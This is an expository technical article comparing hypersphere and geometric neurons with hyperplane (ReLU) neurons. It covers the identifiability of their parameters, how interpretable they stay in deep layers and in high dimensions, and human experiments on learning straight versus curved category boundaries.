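Without activation functions, the hidden layer has a further freedom that affects centres as well as radii. Let z be the list of hidden outputs. A neuron in the next layer computes

½Γ(R² − ||z − C||²)

where the capital letters stand for its own scale factor, radius and centre. Rotating z and every C by the same rotation Q leaves all the distances unchanged, so the network's outputs stay the same. The first layer can produce the rotated list Qz, because each hidden output is a dot product with the embedded input, and mixing the outputs only requires mixing the weights.

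For example, two hidden neurons might have surfaces that are unit circles centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Rotating their outputs, z₁ and z₂, by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

| Hidden neuron | Weights | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| First, before | (0, 0, −0.5, 1) | unit circle around (0, 0) |
| Second, before | (2, 0, 1.5, 1) | unit circle around (2, 0) |
| First, after | (2, 0, 1, 2)/√2 | the single point (1, 0) |
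| Second, after | (2, 0, 2, 0)/√2 | the line x₁ = 1 |

The rotation doesn't change the distances used by the next layer. For example, suppose the input is (0.5, 0) and a neuron in the next layer has its centre at (1, 0) in the latent space. The original hidden outputs are 0.375 and −0.625, at a squared distance of 0.781 from that centre. After the rotation, the outputs are −0.177 and −0.707 and the centre is at (0.707, −0.707), but the squared distance is still 0.781. The hidden layer of the same classifier can therefore be described either as two overlapping tests of closeness or as one such test and a flat boundary.

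Adding a constant to a hidden output doesn't change the network's output either, if every centre in the next layer moves by the same amount. For example, adding 1.5 to z₁ turns the first unit circle into a circle of radius 2. The network's output therefore doesn't determine the hidden radii in the activation-free version of the earlier sphere network that Melnyk and colleagues tested, which has one 12-dimensional sphere per hidden neuron. Multiplying all the hidden outputs by one number also makes no difference, since the next layer's weights can adjust.

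These freedoms let the small Tetris network's 128 weights vary in at least 23 independent ways without changing any class score. Its four geometric neurons have three spare radii each, which makes 12. Rotations of the four-dimensional latent space add 6, shifts add 4, and the common scaling adds 1.

The closest published parallel is a network that rescales its vector of hidden outputs by an amount that depends only on the vector's Euclidean norm. Ganev, van Laarhoven and Walters (2021), in *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks*, show that one can rotate the hidden layers of such a network without changing its output. They use this to remove neurons with no loss of accuracy.

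The same is possible with spheres. If an activation-free network has two inputs, every hidden output depends only on x₁, x₂ and ||x||². The outputs therefore occupy at most three dimensions, however many hidden neurons there are, and rotating and shifting the latent space can make all but three of them zero. The same network could be drawn as fifty learned circles or as three surfaces.

### Why ReLU hyperplanes stay where they are

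A standard ReLU network lacks this freedom. Its output is made of flat pieces, normally with a crease where the input crosses a first-layer neuron's hyperplane, because the neuron switches on or off there. Mixing two neurons would move the creases and change the output. The Tetris network's scores, by contrast, are smooth polynomials of degree four, with no crease or other special feature at the surface of a hidden sphere. Ganev and colleagues note more generally that activation functions applied to each neuron separately single out particular axes in the hidden layer.

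*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two changes that always preserve a ReLU network's output: reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither change moves a first-layer hyperplane. For example, doubling the weights and bias in 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12 gives 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 24, which is zero on the same line.

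It is harder to establish how often these are the only possible changes. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every design with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has some range of weights for which these are the only possible changes. The number of independent ways such a design's output can vary is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. This is 134 − 6 = 128 for the standard network in the Tetris experiment and at most 128 − 23 = 105 for the geometric network.

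The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to network designs, not to all the weights a design can have. They construct ranges of weights that can vary continuously without changing the output, even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute it. Hyperplanes are therefore not always identifiable. But ReLU networks can have a fully determined set of hidden surfaces, whereas activation-free sphere networks with two or more hidden neurons never do, because they always allow a rotation.

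Grillo and Montúfar also cite recent results showing that networks with polynomial activation functions are identifiable up to reordering and scaling if the degree is high enough, so smoothness alone does not prevent identification. Those networks apply the polynomial to each neuron separately, while a sphere layer sums the squares of all the hidden outputs, and rotating those outputs does not change the sum.

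### Making the spheres identifiable

Replacing the separate constants in each geometric neuron with one bias removes the spare radii. For four points in three dimensions, this leaves 17 weights instead of 20. The neuron can still compute exactly the same functions, and its output now determines every weight. However, it no longer has a sphere for each point. It has four centres, four scale factors and one threshold for the weighted sum of squared distances.

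In *On Learning Deep O(n)-Equivariant Hyperspheres*, Melnyk and colleagues add a shared bias to the sphere's own constant. They write that the embedding already models a bias implicitly and that the extra one increases the neuron's capacity. With a scale factor of 1, however, adding b to ½(r² − ||x − c||²) is the same as adding 2b to r². All the rotated copies of a sphere share its radius and the bias, so the bias adds nothing that the neuron could not already compute. It also means that the radius can't be recovered from the neuron's output, because different pairs of r and b with the same r² + 2b give the same output.

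Fixing the hidden axes requires an activation function. Putting ReLU after each hidden sum would rule out general rotations and shifts, and the output's slope would change abruptly at each hidden surface. ReLU would not recover the separate radii of a geometric neuron, because they merge into one number before the activation function applies. It might also reduce accuracy, since both sphere networks in the Tetris experiment did much better without an activation function.

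The function must also treat the neurons separately. *Quiver neural networks* (2022) considers functions that multiply a vector of outputs by a single number, and proves that rotating before such a function gives the same result as rotating after it only if the number depends only on the vector's length. The optional non-linear step that Melnyk and colleagues add to their equivariant spheres is of this kind, since it divides a neuron's vector of outputs by an amount that depends on the vector's length. They need the step to respect rotations of the input, but the same property is a drawback for someone who wants each hidden output to have a fixed meaning.

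A more cautious approach is to interpret only the quantities that all equivalent networks share. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) does this for ReLU networks by multiplying the weights along each path through the network, which gives one number per path and cancels any rescaling of the neurons on it. For a geometric neuron on its own, the shared quantities are its centres, its scale factors and the weighted sum of its squared radii. For a hidden layer that can rotate and shift, they include the relative distances between inputs in the latent space, but not the surface of any one neuron.

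Such quantities may carry little information about spheres. The 2026 Tetris network of Melnyk and colleagues measures squared distances between pairs of points with ten spherical neurons, averages the results and passes them to a linear output layer. After averaging, the ten neurons provide ten rescaled versions of a single number, the shape's average squared distance, which is enough to tell the seven shapes apart.

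| Shape | Sum of the six squared distances |
|---|---|
| Square | 8 |
| Corner | 9 |
| Remaining shape of the mirror pair | 10 |
| T | 11 |
| Zigzag | 12 |
| L | 14 |
| Line | 20 |

The network's perfect accuracy therefore doesn't depend on any particular set of ten spheres, and nobody could reconstruct them from its answers.

Multiplying the results of spheres, instead of adding them, can make a radius matter again. Melnyk and colleagues describe a test for two points and one sphere:

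δ = −½||x₁ − x₂||² (X₁·S)(X₂·S)

The product is positive only if one point is inside the sphere and the other outside, so changing the radius can change its sign. But the product also changes when the input rotates. To prevent that, the paper replaces the single sphere with its rotated copies and adds up the products, but the sum no longer shows whether a particular sphere separates the points.

### Ellipsoids and other quadrics

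Even a uniquely determined sphere depends on the units of measurement. If petal width is converted from centimetres to millimetres while length stays in centimetres, a circle becomes an ellipse, which a hypersphere neuron trained on the new numbers can't learn. A circle with a radius of 1.5 in the new coordinates would allow petals to differ from its centre by up to 1.5 cm in length but only 1.5 mm in width. Changing the units therefore changes which boundaries a hypersphere neuron can learn, whereas a standard neuron can keep the same boundary by adjusting a weight.

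Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation avoids an arbitrary choice of units, but the sphere's proportions in centimetres then depend on which flowers were in the training set. Laser scan points don't have this problem because all three coordinates are lengths in the same unit.

An ellipsoid has a separate weight for each measurement. Its neuron can compute

½(t − Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ)²)

where t is a threshold and a larger aᵢ means that the neuron tolerates less difference in measurement i. A change of units only changes aᵢ and cᵢ. For a lone neuron the output again determines everything, provided that no aᵢ is zero, and the number of weights is 2n + 1 for n measurements.

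Melnyk and colleagues describe an earlier design of this kind, the hyperellipsoidal neuron, whose surface can also become a sphere, a cylinder or a pair of planes. A cylinder has an axis instead of a single centre, so the learned centre's position along that axis has no meaning. The designers used class labels to train the radii but not the centre. Training the centre without labels ties it more closely to where the data lie, whereas ordinary training can place it far outside the data if that separates the classes.

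The hyperconic neuron, which Melnyk and colleagues also describe, can use any quadric. Its designers put such neurons in the hidden layer and hypersphere neurons in the output layer. A quadric remains a quadric after any change of units or rotation of the axes, but it may have no meaningful centre. A paraboloid has no centre at all, and the centre of the hyperbola x₁² − x₂² = 1 is (0, 0), which lies between its two branches and may be far from every example of the class they enclose.

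The shapes can also come directly from groups of examples. *Dendrite ellipsoidal neuron* (2017) modifies a type of network that encloses examples in boxes, using ellipsoids instead. The method finds clusters in the data, converts each one into an ellipsoid and uses the ellipsoids to classify new inputs. It outperformed existing training methods for the box-based networks on three artificial and eight real datasets. A reader can inspect the cluster that each ellipsoid describes, so the ellipsoid's centre and size have a meaning that doesn't depend on how later calculations combine them. The clustering method affects both, however, and could divide the same examples differently.

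## Whether the reading holds in deeper layers and many dimensions

Even when a neuron's weights determine a sphere, it is a sphere only in the space of that neuron's inputs. For a neuron in a later layer, this is a latent space, which may have hundreds of dimensions in an image classifier. Depth and high dimension make the sphere's centre and radius harder to interpret, but they also make hyperplanes harder to interpret.

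### A circle in the second layer

Consider again the two hidden neurons whose surfaces are unit circles around (0, 0) and (2, 0). Their outputs are

z₁ = ½(1 − x₁² − x₂²) and z₂ = ½(1 − (x₁ − 2)² − x₂²)

A spherical neuron in the next layer tests whether the point (z₁, z₂) lies inside a circle with centre C and radius R:

(z₁ − C₁)² + (z₂ − C₂)² < R²

The hidden outputs already contain squares of the inputs, and this test squares them again, so the neuron's surface has degree four in the inputs. The table shows three such circles.

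| Centre and radius in the latent space | Inputs that land on the centre | Inputs inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), radius 1 | (1, 1.41) and (1, −1.41) | two separate ovals |
| (−1, −1), radius 1.5 | (1, 1.41) and (1, −1.41) | one region with a narrow waist |
| (0.5, 0.5), radius 1 | none | one oval around (1, 0) |

The first circle becomes two ovals because the hidden outputs depend only on an input's distances from (0, 0) and (2, 0), so an input above the line through these points gives the same outputs as its mirror image below. No input maps to the third circle's centre, because that input would have to be at both (0, 0) and (2, 0). A reader who looked for inputs that map to these centres would find two typical examples in the first two cases and none in the third.

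Each further spherical layer doubles the degree, so a third layer gives surfaces of degree eight. In the Tetris network, the output neurons' surfaces have degree four in 12 coordinates. A general surface of this kind has 1,820 coefficients, but the network has only 128 weights, so it can produce only a small subset of these surfaces. If two output neurons have equal scale factors, the fourth-degree terms cancel, and the boundary between their classes is a quadric.

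### Bent hyperplanes

Hyperplanes in deeper layers don't stay flat in the input space either. Suppose two first-layer neurons compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and a second-layer neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 1. Its surface is a straight line in the latent space, but in the input space it follows x₁ + x₂ = 1 where both inputs are positive, x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, and x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative. One more unit of x₁ adds 1 to the result only where x₁ is positive.

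Within each flat piece, however, the usual reading is still exact. The neuron has a weight there for every input, which a program can calculate. The standard Tetris network has six hidden neurons, whose hyperplanes can divide the 12-dimensional input space into 2⁶ = 64 regions, each with its own set of weights.

The spherical network needs no such division, since one polynomial describes each output everywhere. But a surface of degree four generally contains no piece of a sphere, so the second-layer centre and radius don't correspond to anything in the input space. One can still calculate how fast the output changes with each input at a given point, but this treats the surface as locally flat.

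The spherical reading therefore loses more with depth than the hyperplane reading does. The advantage of hyperplanes may still be small in practice. A large network has so many regions that Balestriero and colleagues found no more than one image in any of them, and weights that hold exactly for only one image are not much of a general rule.

### Four points in one vector

The reading can also fail in the first layer, when a network joins four 3D points into one 12-dimensional vector. Melnyk and colleagues write that a rigid movement of the object is then no longer equivalent to a rigid movement of the vector. Moving the object rigidly still moves the vector rigidly, but the 12-dimensional space also allows many other rigid movements. Of its 78 independent rigid movements (66 rotations and 12 shifts), only six come from moving a solid object.

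Different kinds of change to a shape can also move its vector the same distance in the larger space. Moving one corner of a Tetris shape by 2 units shifts the vector by 2, and so does moving all four corners by 1 unit each, because √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The first change distorts the shape, while the second may only slide it along the table. A 12-dimensional sphere centred on the original vector contains both changed vectors or neither, so a vector near the centre doesn't necessarily represent a similar shape.

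### "Inside" and "near" in 768 dimensions

A photograph's latent vector often has 768 coordinates, and in a space with that many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Shrinking the radius of an n-dimensional ball by 1% leaves 0.99ⁿ of its volume. The outer 1% of the radius therefore contains the other 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 99.96% when n = 768.

Distances also change as the number of dimensions, n, grows. Suppose two random points have coordinates drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each coordinate adds 2 to their squared distance on average, so the distance is about √(2n). Its standard deviation stays close to 1, however large n becomes.

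| Dimensions | Volume in the outer 1% of the radius | Distance between two random points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.26 ± 0.95 |
| 12 | 11.4% | 4.80 ± 0.99 |
| 128 | 72.4% | 15.97 ± 1.00 |
| 768 | 99.96% | 39.18 ± 1.00 |

In three dimensions, "inside the sphere" suggests a range of cases, from almost identical to the centre to only just acceptable, but in 768 dimensions practically every point of an evenly filled ball is only just acceptable. The radius also has to be very precise, because a ball around the average of the Gaussian points contains about 2% of them at a radius of 26.3 and about 98% at 29.1.

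Being "near" also means less in many dimensions. Of 1,000 random points, the nearest to a given point is typically about 36 units away and the farthest about 42, so calling the nearest one "similar" would be misleading. The average is also unlike any of the points, since they all lie about 27.7 units from it.

These figures describe points that vary independently in every direction, but real data rarely do. Perwass and colleagues' 360 photographs of a turning screw have 1,225 pixels each, but only the screw's angle changes, so the pictures lie along a closed curve in pixel space. Such data have a low intrinsic dimension. Points that vary in only three directions have the distances in the table's first row, even in a space with 768 dimensions.

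The closest pairs of points mostly remain the closest when the other directions contain a little noise. If three directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 765 have 0.1, the three contribute 6 to the average squared distance and the noise contributes 15.3. But the noise contribution varies by only about 0.8 from pair to pair, so it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. A sphere with a larger radius can allow for this extra amount. Whether a ball in a latent space has a meaningful inside therefore depends on how many directions the data vary substantially in, which researchers can estimate before drawing the ball.

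### Planes that can separate anything

Hyperplanes have a similar problem. A point drawn from a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions is about 27.7 units from the centre but typically only about 1 unit from any given hyperplane through the centre. There are also so many possible directions that some hyperplane can separate almost any two small sets of examples, even if the sets don't differ in a meaningful way.

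Thomas Cover made this exact in 1965. Take N points in n dimensions, with no accidental alignments such as three points of a plane on one line. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two labelled groups. A hyperplane can produce

2 × [(N − 1 choose 0) + (N − 1 choose 1) + ... + (N − 1 choose n)]

of these divisions, where "N − 1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1. If N is at most n + 1, this covers all of them. If N is 2(n + 1), it covers exactly half. The same formula works for spheres with n + 1 in place of n, because a hypersphere neuron is a standard neuron with one extra input.

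| Points in the plane | Divisions by a line | Divisions by a circle or line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| 6 | 32 of 64 | 52 of 64 |
| 8 | 58 of 256 | 128 of 256 |

In many dimensions, the share of two-class divisions that a surface can make drops abruptly as points are added, and hyperplanes and spheres differ very little. With 768 coordinates, a hyperplane can make every division of 769 points, about 99% of the divisions of 1,450 points, half of those of 1,538 and about 6% of those of 1,600. A sphere can make half of the divisions of 1,540 points. Perfect separation of a few hundred examples is therefore no evidence that either kind of surface matches a concept.

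In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to find concept activation vectors for 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars, in a late layer of ResNet50, an image network. They trained each classifier on 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that didn't, and all 148 separated their training pictures perfectly. The layer has far more coordinates than each classifier had training pictures, so by Cover's result one would expect the same even if the labels had been shuffled.

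On new pictures the classifiers were right 81% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They had therefore learned something, but it might not have been the concept. To test this for horses, the researchers collected 50 pictures without a horse that the horse classifier had wrongly accepted, trained a second classifier to tell them from other pictures without horses, and tested it on pictures of real horses. Across all the concepts, classifiers trained this way reached 74%, although their training pictures contained no examples of the concept.

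The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for sinks and toilets, which often appear together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable measure of concept alignment (how well a vector captures the intended concept), and that much of the classifiers' success comes from things that merely accompany the concept. The size of the effect is less certain, because the first classifier was trained on pictures of horses and was used to pick the second one's training pictures, so some information about horses may have reached the second classifier indirectly.

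Perfect separation also doesn't determine a single direction, because many hyperplanes fit equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that different training methods produced noticeably different vectors. A curved boundary doesn't prevent any of these problems. The same paper lists Crabbé and van der Schaar's work on concept activation regions among the studies that relied on accuracy, and a region, like a direction, can reflect the context in which a concept usually appears.

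### Separating real concepts

A test for a separating hyperplane is more informative when there are many more examples than coordinates. *RAPTOR* (2026) studied classifiers trained on few examples, so its test is less informative. It checked 28 layers on each of six text datasets and found a hyperplane that separated the training data in 152 of the 168 cases. A simpler training method found one in 144. The fitting procedure sometimes stopped before converging, so some of the remaining cases may also be separable by a hyperplane, and *RAPTOR* treats the result as a rough diagnosis.

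*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* provides a stronger test on two datasets. The first, Imagenette, contains photographs from ten classes, and the network DINOv3 converts each photograph into a vector with 768 coordinates. The second contains sentences from Yelp reviews, each represented as a vector with 1,536 coordinates and labeled with its review's star rating.

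For each class, the researchers used a linear classifier with a heavy penalty for mistakes to look for one hyperplane separating that class from all the others. If mistakes remained, they raised the penalty a hundredfold and tried again, up to four fits. A separating hyperplane exists only if the convex hull of the class, the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points, doesn't overlap the convex hull of all the other classes' points combined.

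On Imagenette, the hyperplanes reached an F1 score of about 0.998 on the data they were fitted to. The easiest class was tench, a fish, with an error of about one in 100,000. An error that small requires at least 100,000 examples. A hyperplane can make half of all possible two-way divisions of 1,538 examples, but far fewer of 100,000, so chance can't explain the separation. Flat surfaces therefore separate the ten classes almost completely in this latent space. But Imagenette was designed to be easy and its classes are mutually exclusive, so the result may not hold for concepts such as stripes.

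The Yelp ratings are harder to separate, with one-star sentences the easiest to tell from the rest and four-star sentences the hardest. The paper also matched each class with combinations of sparse autoencoder units, and the combinations of ReLU units were wrong on about 17% of the Yelp data, compared with about 4% of Imagenette. The labels may be part of the difficulty. A sentence such as "The food was good" can occur in reviews with three, four or five stars, so identical points can have different labels, and no surface of any shape can separate them.

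The same paper has a result that favours spheres. It bounds the error that remains when m hyperplanes together enclose a smooth rounded region, such as a ball, in r dimensions. The error shrinks at least as fast as

m^(−2/(r − 1))

Halving the bound takes twice as many planes in three dimensions, about 181 times as many in 16 dimensions, and about 2³⁸³ times as many in 768. When the researchers built such enclosures in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, the errors followed the formula or fell somewhat faster. One hypersphere neuron can describe a ball exactly in any number of dimensions. But this advantage matters only where a class has to be enclosed, and on Imagenette one plane per class was nearly enough.

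### The boundary around a photograph

The surfaces considered so far belong to single neurons or lie in a latent space. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the decision surfaces of whole networks in pixel space. They used two designs of image network and small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, drawn from ten classes. One version of each network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which includes pictures altered slightly to fool the network.

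The researchers started from 100 photographs that the networks classified correctly. For each one, a program searched for the smallest change that would alter the classification. It then repeated the search, each time requiring the new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it had 50 directions. The researchers also picked 100 random directions within the space that these changes span, and followed each until the classification changed.

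The boundary was close in all of these directions. The distance to it grew smoothly and slowly with each added direction, mostly over the first few. The table shows how many photographs out of 100 changed class within a given length, calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for one design.

| Training and length of change | First direction | Fifth direction | Tenth direction |
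|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial, 1 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial, 2 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 0.25, spread evenly across the image, alters each value by about 1 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, which is too small for anyone to see.

A single hyperplane can't produce this pattern, because one direction leads straight to it and every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to it. A sphere centred on the photograph would put the boundary at the same distance in every direction, which is much closer to what the researchers found.

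However, the surface's curvature shows that it is not a sphere. At any point, a surface has a separate curvature for each of several perpendicular directions. On a sphere of radius r they all equal 1/r, and on a hyperplane they are all zero. Paiton and colleagues derived a new formula for these curvatures and tested it on spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, where it was correct to within rounding error and two earlier formulas were not. They then applied it to the decision surface near each of 50 photographs, using ten directions per photograph. Every boundary point they examined had curvatures of both signs, so the surface bent towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others, like a saddle.

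In the networks with ordinary training, the boundary near a photograph tended to have negative average curvature, so it bent away from the photograph more than it closed around it. A boundary that formed a ball around the photograph would have positive curvature everywhere. The boundary curved more strongly in the directions the search had found than in random ones, and more strongly near altered photographs than between two unaltered ones.

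The method limits these results in several ways. The 50 directions are a small share of the 3,072 available, and the program chose them because the boundary was close. The researchers left out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the random directions in the ordinary network, so the average distance may be too short. On handwritten digits, the program found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. A ReLU network's surface is flat except at its creases, so the researchers measured curvature in networks trained with a smooth activation function, which they report hardly affected accuracy.

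Training affected the boundary more than the network's design or accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the photographs and made it flatter, especially close to them. How well a local hyperplane approximates a network's decision surface therefore depends partly on the network's training, and engineers can improve the approximation without changing the type of neuron.

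## Whether people understand one kind of boundary better

To find out whether people understand spherical boundaries better than hyperplanes, researchers could train a spherical and a planar classifier on the same data until the two were about equally accurate, and show each to a different group of people. They would then compare how accurately and quickly each group predicted its classifier's answers.

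The papers that introduced hypersphere and geometric neurons report no experiment on whether people understand curved boundaries better than flat ones. The closest studies with people compare other things, so the evidence is indirect.

The result would probably depend on how the researchers presented the classifiers. On a chart of petal length against petal width, people can easily see which side of a line a flower is on, or whether it is inside a circle. With numbers alone, both tasks take some arithmetic. For a flower with petals 3 cm long and 1 cm wide, checking the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12 means adding 9 and 4 and comparing the total with 12. Checking the circle of radius 1.5 around (4, 1.5) means adding the squares of 1 and 0.5 and comparing the total with 2.25. The circle takes slightly more work, but someone who needs only a rough answer may find it easier, because they can judge whether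 the petals are close to 4 cm by 1.5 cm.

### Drawing a boundary from examples

*DIVINE* (2021) proposes a method for choosing training examples that strongly influenced a classifier and also differ from one another. In one experiment, 20 people saw a few points coloured by the classifier's predicted class and drew a line where they thought the prediction changed. Their lines were closer to the true boundary when the method had chosen the points than when the points were random or chosen for influence alone.

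The researchers described each line by its slope and intercept, and measured closeness by the cosine similarity between the drawn and true values. If they compared the two numbers directly, this measure can mislead, because the lines y = x + 1 and y = 2x + 2 would count as a perfect match. The experiment also provides no evidence about curves, because a slope and an intercept can only describe a straight line, so the researchers could not have recorded a curved answer.

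*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes a program in which users choose training examples for a classifier and watch its boundary change on a map. While designing it, the researchers noticed that more complex algorithms, especially those with non-linear boundaries, needed many more examples before the teaching felt interactive. Even the simplest algorithms were difficult at first for people who knew nothing about machine learning. The need for more examples counts slightly against curved boundaries, but the observation was informal, and the researchers did not measure how well people understood the boundaries.

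### Learning curved boundaries by practice

Psychologists have experimented with straight and curved boundaries for longer. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a shape, guesses which of two categories it belongs to, and is told whether the guess was right. After hundreds of trials, the answers show which boundary, if any, the participant has learned.

*Complex decision rules in categorization* (Ashby and Maddox, 1992) reports three such experiments with curved boundaries. Some participants saw rectangles that varied in width and height, and others saw circles that varied in size, with a radial line that varied in angle. Each stimulus can therefore be plotted as a point in a plane. The categories overlapped, so even the best possible boundary produced some errors. *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization* (Maddox and Ashby, 1993) reports the participants' accuracy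 in their last session.

| Experiment | Best possible curve | Best possible straight line | Eight participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 65% | 68% to 82% |
| 2 | 78% | 60% | 59% to 73% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 81% to 91% |

Of the 24 participants, 23 did better than anyone could have done with a straight line. (The 91% is above the theoretical best, which can happen by luck in a limited number of trials.)

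Maddox and Ashby also fitted boundaries to each person's answers. A quadratic curve, such as a circle, ellipse or parabola, fitted significantly better than a straight line for all 24 people in the last session and for 21 in the first. There is evidence that the other three began with straight lines. People in earlier experiments had also tended to use a straight line, even where an ellipse would have been best.

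People can learn curved boundaries with three to five sessions of practice, but they may find straight ones easier. In two similar experiments with straight boundaries, all 12 participants finished with at least 75% correct, when the best possible score was 80%. With curved boundaries, some participants finished as much as 22 percentage points below the best possible score. However, the categories also differed in other ways, such as how much they overlapped, so the shape of the boundary may not explain the gap.

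### Categories that neither surface can separate

In *Linear separability in classification learning*, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) tried to control for such differences. They ran four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability has a major effect on how easily people learn categories. The last experiment used photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and type of smile.

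Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, point out that this experiment had only 16 people in each group, and that only 11 of the 32 mastered the categories. They repeated it with 270 students and simpler stimuli, squares and triangles that were small or large and black or white. Each category had three members, and the students went through all six shapes 25 times. Average similarity within and between categories was the same in both conditions. The table gives example categories for each condition.

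| Kind | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | large black square, small black triangle, large white triangle | small black square, large white square, small white triangle |
| Not linearly separable | small black square, large black square, small white triangle | large white square, large white triangle, small black triangle |

In the separable pair of categories, members of category A have at least two of the features "triangle", "large" and "black", so counting these features is enough to tell the categories apart. No weighted sum of features can separate the other pair. Its category A contains the large black square and the small white triangle, which are opposites in every feature, and its category B contains two other opposites, the large white square and the small black triangle. In any weighted sum, the scores of two opposites add up to the same total, whichever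 opposites they are, so these two shapes in A can't both score higher than the two in B.

The students learned the non-separable categories more easily. During training they answered 80.6% of trials correctly, compared with 74.5% for the separable categories. In a test without feedback, the scores were 92.3% and 83.8%. Levering and colleagues calculate that the original experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of this size.

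This is good evidence that straight boundaries are not always easier, but it is not evidence that spheres are easier. With yes-or-no features, a sphere is equivalent to a hyperplane, so neither can separate the categories the students did better with.

A more likely explanation is that some categories are easier to put into words. *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty* (Rosedahl and Ashby, 2022) uses a measure called Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest description of a category that uses only features joined by "and" and "or". In the table's non-separable pair, category A is "black and square, or small and white and triangle", which mentions five features. The paper gives the separable categories a complexity of eight, although "at least two out of three" is a short rule for anyone who thinks of counting.

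The same complexity measure fits older results. Three well-known category structures all have a complexity of six, but only one is linearly separable. People made errors on 6.5% of trials with that one, and on 6.1% and 7.5% with the other two.

Categories with three members may also be a poor guide to larger ones, because people can memorise the members. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) repeated earlier studies, using larger, more distinct categories. Its results suggest that typical examples and linear separability may matter more for such categories. Most classes neural classifiers learn have many members, so this finding may be more relevant to them than the experiments with six shapes.

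### A straight boundary and a parabola

Rosedahl and Ashby designed the fairest comparison of straight and curved boundaries. They showed 120 students discs whose stripes varied in width and angle, and each student learned one pair of categories over 600 trials. On a plot of stripe width against angle, the first group's categories were two strips, each 50 units long, on either side of a diagonal line. The second group's strips curved along either side of a parabola, with the same gap between them. The third group had the same diagonal line as the first, but its strips were 80 units long.

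To make the straight and curved versions equally hard in other respects, the researchers used a measure of difficulty that compares the similarity of stimuli within a category with their similarity between categories. This measure does not depend on the boundary's shape. The table shows the predicted difficulty (higher is harder) and the accuracy in the last 100 trials. The accuracy figures cover only the 75 students who did not appear to be guessing or using a simple rule.

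| Boundary | Predicted difficulty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Line, short strips | 0.571 | 85% |
| Parabola | 0.574 | 82% |
| Line, long strips | 0.585 | 77% |

The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. When the researchers included all 120 students, the short strips and the parabola gave almost identical results, and the data were 5.9 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Among the 75 students, this ratio was only 2.3, which is weak evidence that there was no difference.

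The study suggests that curvature does not make categories harder to learn. However, the curved categories needed a longer boundary to equalise the predicted difficulty, so the result depends partly on the measure used to predict it. The experiment also did not test whether people can learn a category inside a closed curve, because a parabola is open at one end, whereas a sphere encloses its category completely.

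Across all the students, the longer strips raised errors from 23% to 32%, even though the same line was the boundary in both versions. The students were evidently influenced by differences parallel to the boundary, which don't affect a planar classifier's output.

The direction of the boundary mattered more than its shape. In a second experiment, with 80 other students, Rosedahl and Ashby turned the strips by 45 degrees, so that only one feature, either the width or the angle of the stripes, determined the category. Accuracy rose to 94%, and the length of the strips no longer made a difference. Students in the first experiment had averaged only 77% with the same short strips on either side of a diagonal line. These were separate experiments, but the 17-point gap is much larger than any difference Rosedahl and Ashby found between a line and a parabola.

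For a planar classifier, this suggests that the weights matter more than the flatness. A hyperplane with one large weight is effectively a rule such as "petals longer than 3 cm". A hyperplane that weighs length against width is just as flat, but people find it much harder to learn. A sphere always uses every measurement, so it can't approximate a one-feature rule unless its centre is so far away that the surface is nearly flat.

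### Concepts as convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has proposed that natural concepts, such as colours, are convex regions in a space of perceived qualities. A region is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. For example, if two shades are red, so are all the shades between them. *Concept Formation*, a paper from Lund University, uses a similar model, in which everything a person perceives is a point and every concept is a region.

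Comparing things with typical examples can produce convex regions. For example, if people name each shade after the nearest typical colour, measured by ordinary distance, each colour occupies a convex region with flat faces.

Convexity doesn't clearly favour spheres or hyperplanes. Both sides of a hyperplane are convex, and so is the inside of a sphere. The outside of a sphere is not convex, because the point halfway between two outside points can lie inside the sphere. A sphere therefore suits a concept such as "red" when everything else is just "not red". If the classifier has to choose between two natural concepts, such as red and orange, then of the two surfaces only a hyperplane can give each concept a convex region.

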